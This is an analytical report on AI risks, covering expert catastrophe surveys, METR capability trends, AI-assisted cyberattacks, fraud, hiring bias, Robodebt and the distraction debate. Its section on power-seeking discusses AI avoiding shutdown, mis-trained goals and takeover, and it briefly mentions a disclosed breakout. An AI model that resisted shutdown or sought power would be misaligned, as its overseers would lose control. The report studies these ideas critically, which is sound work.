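On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. When they assumed that both took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, they still put five risks above 10% and none below 5%.

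The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe, followed by two others that stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
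| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Environmental harm | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% |

The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, so these are not forecasts of extinction. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, which is about 0.1% of what the world now produces in a year. An expert who expected a cyberattack that cost as much but killed nobody could therefore have predicted a "catastrophe". The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

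The results don't clearly favour either side of the dispute. People who fear extinction worry most about dangerous capabilities and weapons, while their critics more often talk about concentrated power, false information and inequality. The experts put all of these concerns near the top. They also disagreed about what mattered most. When they chose three main concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

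Readers also cannot combine the percentages into an overall chance of catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether the risks share causes. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same events would cause most of them, the chance would be much lower.

The high figures may partly reflect who took part. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI have more reason to volunteer, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. In forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. That definition explains some of the difference from the survey, but Saeri and colleagues also note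 that experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The panel agreed more about who is responsible for reducing the risks, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. The panel was not asked which measures would work, so a high rating is a reason to look for a remedy but does not show that one exists.

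### Would a powerful AI seek power?

Some critics think the idea of an AI takeover is confused, whatever probability people assign to it. Milton Mueller, a co-founder of the Internet Governance Project, makes this case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He attributes the fear to three fallacies: that a machine could have unlimited, all-purpose intelligence, that it would have human-like goals and a will to survive, and that superior intelligence would give it unlimited power over resources and institutions.

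The third point is the most persuasive. Even a brilliant AI would need electricity, chips and usually people's cooperation, and intelligence doesn't guarantee any of them. But an AI could be dangerous without unlimited intelligence or human-like desires. A chess program, for example, beats almost everyone without wanting to win. The harder question is whether training could produce a system that acts as if it were pursuing power.

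Those who think so often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power, money and survival are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all pursue them. An AI that is trying to cure cancer, for example, can't succeed if someone switches it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

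1. Power would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of AI systems would therefore seek power.
3. They would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Warnings of extinction depend on the claim that an AI would sacrifice humanity to gain power, which doesn't follow from power being useful to it. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI might similarly value power without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it.

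One defence of the third claim is that training often instils the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but points out that they are small and that many involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

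This is weak evidence of safety. It shows that the model could recognise the right answer in conversation, but the worry is what a more capable system would do during a long task with nobody watching.

The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) defined the power an AI has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the AI would get by acting as well as possible from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for that state itself. E means the average over all the goals the AI might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to the future. Roughly, an AI has more power in states where it could do well at more kinds of goal.

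Researchers have proved that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer options under most goals. Suppose an AI can end up switched off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four. Most of these goals therefore favour staying on, and with 99 rooms the share would be 99%.

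Thorstad's first objection is that this method of counting would also justify an implausible fix. Engineers could replace the "off" state with a "Dreamland" of 1,000 harmless states that the AI could never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Most goals would then favour Dreamland, and by this method the danger would disappear. That seems absurd because the number of states is weak evidence of what an AI would want.

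He also objects that training doesn't assign goals at random. A person could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but the number of bad options doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one. Even if an AI did avoid being switched off, it would still be far from taking over the world.

Thorstad's objections to the theorem are strong, but they leave much of the risk unresolved. His third claim is about a wide range of AI systems, and a single sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the version of the argument he examines, Joe Carlsmith claims only that "some" badly designed systems would seek power. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments don't prove catastrophe is likely, but he doesn't show that it is unlikely.

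### The evidence that moved opinion in 2026

At the end of 2025, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, could still argue that in 60 years nobody had seen the feared process, in which AI keeps improving itself. He also argued that research was becoming less productive, because spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while models' annual gains on a standard multiple-choice test had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. That comparison is misleading, because a test with a maximum score leaves less room for improvement as models get better.

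METR, the independent testing group, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

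The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

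Success on these tasks also doesn't carry over fully to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But AI was also improving quickly on real tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

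The gap is wider where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

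Long time horizons make some routes to catastrophe more plausible, since an AI that can work alone for days could carry out a more complicated cyberattack. But they aren't evidence that an AI would attempt one, or that people couldn't stop it.

In its other report that month, METR examined whether AI was speeding up its own development. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase, but it had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for the 1.9 estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3.

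In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Doubling the speed of research, so that a year's progress takes six months, is not yet an explosion, but Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that soon.

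METR's assessment supports the first half of that forecast much better than the second. It weakens El Louadi's claim that there was no sign of self-improvement, and makes it riskier to assume that people will have decades to prepare. But METR measured how fast models were improving, and a fast-improving AI might still do what people want. The breakout that OpenAI disclosed over the summer is more directly relevant to control, but it does not show that an AI could take lasting power over people.

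### Acting too late or acting wrongly

Governments face what researchers call the evidence dilemma. If they wait for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe, that proof might be a catastrophe. Acting before the evidence is clear may mean giving up benefits unnecessarily or choosing a policy that makes the danger worse.

Whether to act now or wait depends on how likely a warning is to come in time. In another invented example, a restriction on AI costs society 5 and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The chance of the catastrophe is 1%. If there is a 90% chance that clear evidence will appear in time to act, the expected loss from waiting is about 1, so waiting is better. If the chance of timely evidence is only 10%, the expected loss is about 9, so acting now is better. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting can't exceed 0.1, so waiting is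 better even with no chance of a warning.

Research can reduce uncertainty about some dangers. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the asteroid YR4 as an example. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is harder to forecast this way, because much of the uncertainty comes from choices people have not yet made. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that are disastrous for people, is more like the asteroid. Its true probability might be zero, and research could help show whether it is. They therefore want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

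The comparison with an asteroid is imperfect because developers keep changing the AI that researchers are trying to understand, whereas astronomers' measurements don't change an asteroid's path. Time is also short, since at METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years, while the EU's main duties for high-risk AI will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. The companies also hold much of the best evidence. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, but the published assessment was heavily redacted, so legislators and the public could not check the most important findings.

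## How large are the harms AI is causing now?

Officials can count the victims of present harms, whereas nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance. It is much harder to determine how many of those people were harmed because of AI. AI's share of a harm is the part that would not have happened without it, and official statistics rarely measure that. Counting every crime that involves AI overstates its effect, because a swindler who writes emails with a chatbot might otherwise have written them by hand. The same count also misses cases, because many victims never learn that AI was involved.

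### Cyberattacks

Japan has unusually good figures on data breaches, because companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data Through Unauthorised Access* (2026), published in Japanese, gives the number of reports for each month:

| 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day |
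|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear more than once.

The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. When a company stores its data with a contractor, both may report the same breach, and *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. The figures also leave out reports made through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms firms.

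AI's share of the October surge is unknown. The commission's table does not include information about AI. Nippon.com's staff write that AI is thought to have helped with many of the breaches, but give no number. Umebayashi (2026) reported for the news site ITmedia that Japan's national cybersecurity office also pointed to attackers' use of AI, but found several cases in which companies had neglected basic precautions.

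Britain has a clearer statement about the use of AI in cyberattacks, but no count of those attacks. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers had combined cheap open models with software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

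The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents search more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. For now they are easy to detect because they make so many attempts. This suggests that AI has so far mainly made known kinds of attack cheaper, which still seriously harms organisations that attackers used to overlook.

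### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The FBI first counted AI-linked fraud in its 2025 figures. Criminals used AI to clone voices, invent social media profiles and fake videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The totals below come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the investment fraud figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

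| Reports to the FBI, 2025 | All | Linked to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses from investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The sum linked to AI is close to the $929 million that Americans reported losing to romance and similar confidence scams, a figure from a brochure by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26%, in a year. Even if all the AI-linked fraud happened only because of AI, it would explain only about a fifth of that rise.

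The FBI warned that its AI figures might be too low. A pensioner who sends money to a cloned voice may keep believing it was a grandchild's, or may never work out how the trick was done. The figures could also be too high, because they cover complaints that refer to AI, and these might include complaints about swindlers who only pretended to sell an AI trading program.

AI's effect is easier to see in sexual deepfakes, which are fake images that show real people naked or in sexual scenes. People could fake such pictures before, but it took skill and time. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-safety charity, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The foundation's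 count depends partly on how hard analysts look, but better searching could hardly explain a 260-fold rise.

### Companion chatbots and children

Character.AI lets people talk to invented personalities. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

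The cases are well documented, but they can't show how common such harm is. Many children are exposed to the risk. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, 72% had tried an AI companion. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Some of them would have been in the same distress without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. To estimate how many people chatbots made worse, researchers would need to follow similar people who did and did not use one.

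### Discrimination in hiring

Researchers test hiring software with audit studies, in which they submit the same CV under different names. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with three language models that can rank CVs. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. These percentages don't measure how large the preferences were.

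Results vary with the model and the method. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five well-known models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models favoured women but marked down Black men. These differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Human recruiters also discriminate. When Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

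A biased program may therefore be no worse than the recruiter it replaces, although if hundreds of employers use the same program, the same person could be rejected by all of them. These studies tested models in a laboratory, and employers seldom disclose which products they use or how much weight they give the scores, so nobody can say how many people have lost a job offer this way.

### Jobs for young workers

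The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

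A relative fall of 13% does not mean that 13% of these people were dismissed. Suppose a firm had 100 young staff in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones. If the less exposed group grew to 110, a 13% relative fall would leave about 96 in the exposed group, and the firm could reach that number just by hiring fewer graduates. The three economists compared workers within the same firms, so a firm's general troubles can't explain the result, but other causes could. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose, and junior programmers may have suffered most.

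Other studies from 2025 found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings could be true even if AI was hurting a small group of young Americans. All three studies used data from before the coding agents of 2026, so they may understate the current effects.

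### Robodebt: a false debt for every missing payslip

The best-documented case of harm from automated decisions did not involve AI in today's sense. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Most of what follows comes from the overview written by a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

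Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt filled the gap in four steps:

1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to the welfare department.
2. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.
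3. If the person didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the computer divided that total equally among the fortnights.
4. Where this average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the department demanded repayment, often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a waiter earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The computer would spread the year's wages of A$26,000 evenly, as A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If that was enough to cancel the benefit, the waiter would seem to owe A$7,150, which is 13 payments of A$500 plus the 10% penalty, when they actually owed nothing.

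The department had compared such records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. Under Robodebt it was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. The letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to reply online. They asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had contacted the department. By January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

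The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimated that about 433,000 people had received unlawful debts, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. These figures don't measure the distress, which news reports linked to at least one suicide within months of the first mass notices.

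Several safeguards should have stopped the scheme. In 2014 the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging income might be unlawful, but officials left both the warning and the averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The welfare department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal, which could have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at the lower level, so other people with false debts could not learn from them.

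The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into Robodebt in 2017. Officials misled him about the legal advice, and he concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

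Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet. The failure was institutional. Officials shifted the burden of proof onto people who often couldn't meet it, and hid the scheme's legal weakness from those who might have stopped it. A modern AI system might have read payslips and made fewer mistakes. But if the same officials had used it, it might also have made unlawful decisions that were harder for a tribunal to analyse than a division of annual income by 26.

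### Why counts of incidents mislead

To track all these harms together, researchers usually use collections of news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from press reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

That rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because the count doesn't account for how much people used AI. If they used it twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use fell by 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in the subject. Incidents differ enormously in size, but the database lists Robodebt as one incident, the same as a chatbot's embarrassing answer.

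Harms that nobody notices never reach the news. Patients whose sepsis Epic's tool missed could not have known that it had failed to raise an alarm, and it took researchers with access to the records to find out. A rejected job applicant likewise cannot know whether a program made a mistake.

Adverse-event reporting would fill some of these gaps. American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, whether or not the press covers them. A similar duty for AI companies would produce standard reports that identify the system, the version, the use and the harm. If companies also reported how many people used each system, officials could calculate rates of harm. Airlines and pilots report near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators find faults before they cause deaths.

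The duty to report breaches let Japanese officials see the surge within weeks, but the published figures don't separate attacks that used AI, so they can't show how much of it AI caused. Companies also can't report problems they haven't noticed. For automated decisions, officials could check a random sample by hand. If 60 of 500 debt notices turned out to be wrong, about 12% of all the notices would probably be wrong too. The Australian government could have done this during the 2015 pilots, before it sent out thousands of notices.

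### Who is responsible, and what is growing

No authority is clearly responsible for some of these harms. No American agency has to approve a companion chatbot before children use it, although a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would need the FDA's permission. No official has the job of noticing that firms have stopped hiring graduates, and it is unclear what such an official should do about it.

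Other harms fall under an authority that does too little. In Australia, a tribunal and an Ombudsman both examined Robodebt, but neither stopped it. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can pursue employers whose software discriminates, but in 2025 it moved to drop complaints about neutral-looking rules that disadvantage one group, a common way for software to discriminate. More research on present harms would not help much in such cases, because they lack an institution willing to act on what people already know.

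Cyberattacks are growing along with AI's capability. At the start of December the NCSC followed its November warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. Fraud and deepfakes may also grow as cloned voices and faked videos become more convincing, and so may job losses if agents can do more of a junior employee's work. The harm from Robodebt did not depend on AI's capability in this way, since a better model would not have made the scheme lawful.

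The growing harms are difficult to assign to either side of the dispute over AI governance. An agent that steals customer records from a retailer does harm now, but a more capable agent could kill many people by shutting down hospitals or a power grid. The attacks behind the NCSC's November warning relied on cheap models and old weaknesses, so they are weak evidence that a catastrophe is close. They do show that attackers adopt new tools within months and that many of their targets have left known faults unrepaired for years.

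## Does talk of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

Someone who reads that AI might wipe out humanity may start to see biased hiring software as a minor problem. They may also become more suspicious of AI, and so worry more about both extinction and biased software. The distraction hypothesis is right only if the first reaction outweighs the second, which researchers can test.

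A good test compares people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't. Rising concern about present harms doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, because that concern might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Critics also use "distraction" for several different effects, and each needs its own evidence:

| Possible effect of talk about extinction | Evidence that would support it |
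|---|---|
| Individuals worry less about present harms | People who read about extinction rate present harms as less serious than people who didn't |
| The media and the public pay less attention to present harms | News coverage and searches about bias or fraud fall below what they would otherwise have been |
| Fewer people act on present harms | People who hear about extinction become less willing to sign a petition about jobs or children's safety |

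Effects on budgets and laws are a separate matter, since officials can neglect a problem that voters care about.

### Three experiments with news headlines

The best evidence on individual concern comes from three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

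Each experiment compared four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks such as discrimination or misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that the style would be the same for every topic.

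Participants then rated various outcomes. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

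The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The figure in brackets is the adjusted *p* value.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
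| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass that test by chance. The adjusted values correct for this.

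People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Without this shift, the experiments could not have tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms were increases, though only the one from Study 1 passed the adjusted test. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, just missed it. Critics of doomsday framing would predict such a fall, because bias and job losses would seem less important next to the end of humanity.

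Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. The rise had an unadjusted *p* value of 0.45, which implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 0.1 is still possible. Two differences between the studies might also matter. Study 2 included Britons, and each participant rated only one present harm, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Any distraction effect is probably small.

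In Study 3, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Equal ratings are odd if people were imagining human extinction, and suggest that the impact question measured severity only crudely.

### What the experiments leave open

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas people have seen real warnings repeatedly for years. The headlines might therefore have a weaker effect than years of coverage. They might also have a stronger one, because people answered the questions immediately after reading and might have felt differently a week later.

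The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the group that saw existential headlines can't show whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about welfare software, and people who would have read the second story then never hear about the software.

Ratings also don't force people to choose between concerns. Suppose someone rates their concern about fraud at nine out of ten and would give $60 of a $100 donation to fraud victims and $40 to preventing catastrophe. After reading about extinction, they might still rate fraud at nine but give its victims only $40. A survey that asked only for ratings would show no distraction, even though the victims would receive a third less. Hoes and Gilardi did include a ranking and a petition for responsible AI development in their earlier studies, but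 in their article they judge the distraction hypothesis by the ratings.

All the participants were members of the public, recruited through a website called Prolific. A legislator with only an hour for AI is under more pressure to choose between present and long-term risks than a survey participant is. In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

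The experiments are still evidence against a claim many critics had made confidently. When the article appeared, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

Study 3 was partly a replication of the first two, but there seems to be no independent replication yet. The closest later study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a science book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. It measured how people's views on existential risk changed during an evening of argument, a much fuller exposure than five headlines. But it focused on the risk and how much priority people gave it, so it can't show whether they came to care less about anything else. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unlikely to be typical.

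### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

An earlier blog post, from late 2023, tried to check the distraction hypothesis by looking at what had happened since warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. It covers only a few months, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

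The most detailed part used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings, but interest in everything to do with AI was rising then. The author therefore used a simple causal model with three assumptions:

1. General interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in a topic such as bias.
2. Interest in extinction may also affect interest in that topic.
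3. Other influences on each kind of interest are unrelated to one another.

If these assumptions are right, removing the effect of general interest in AI leaves the effect of interest in extinction. The post applied the model to 14 topics, critics and organisations. For ten of them, the effect could have been zero. The other four were:

| Search topic | Effect of one standard deviation more interest in extinction | 95% range |
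|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a critic of doomsday framing | +0.4 standard deviations | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Both increases were in searches for critics, and both falls were in searches for subjects. People may have looked up Bender because she was arguing about extinction, not because they had become more interested in biased software. The results therefore give slightly more support to the distraction hypothesis than a count of two rises and two falls suggests.

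The third assumption is the weakest. If novelists sued an AI company in a week when extinction was out of the news, searches for copyright would rise while searches for extinction fell. In the model, this would count as evidence that interest in one displaces interest in the other, even though the lawsuit had nothing to do with extinction. The author accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the result weak evidence.

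The other evidence was weaker still. Several critics of doomsday framing gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of warnings, but follower counts reflect a person's fame more than concern about a harm. Grants also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about $440,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the decision to give some of this money may have come before the warnings.

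On policy, the author pointed out that President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later was evidence that talk of catastrophe does draw attention away from present harms, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophe. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. As a parallel, the author looked at whether concern about climate change had reduced attention to air pollution, but found no clear answer.

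The author thought each strand of evidence was weak, but concluded that together they gave some reason to think the warnings had not yet reduced attention to present harms. None measured news coverage directly, which would require counting articles about particular harms and estimating how many there would have been without the warnings.

Search data suggest that extinction never took up much of the public's attention in those years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread about teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Extinction is therefore unlikely to have displaced many other concerns, although people who worry about it may use different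 search terms.

### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues mainly wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling as often as they pick it as least compelling.

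Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last among most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

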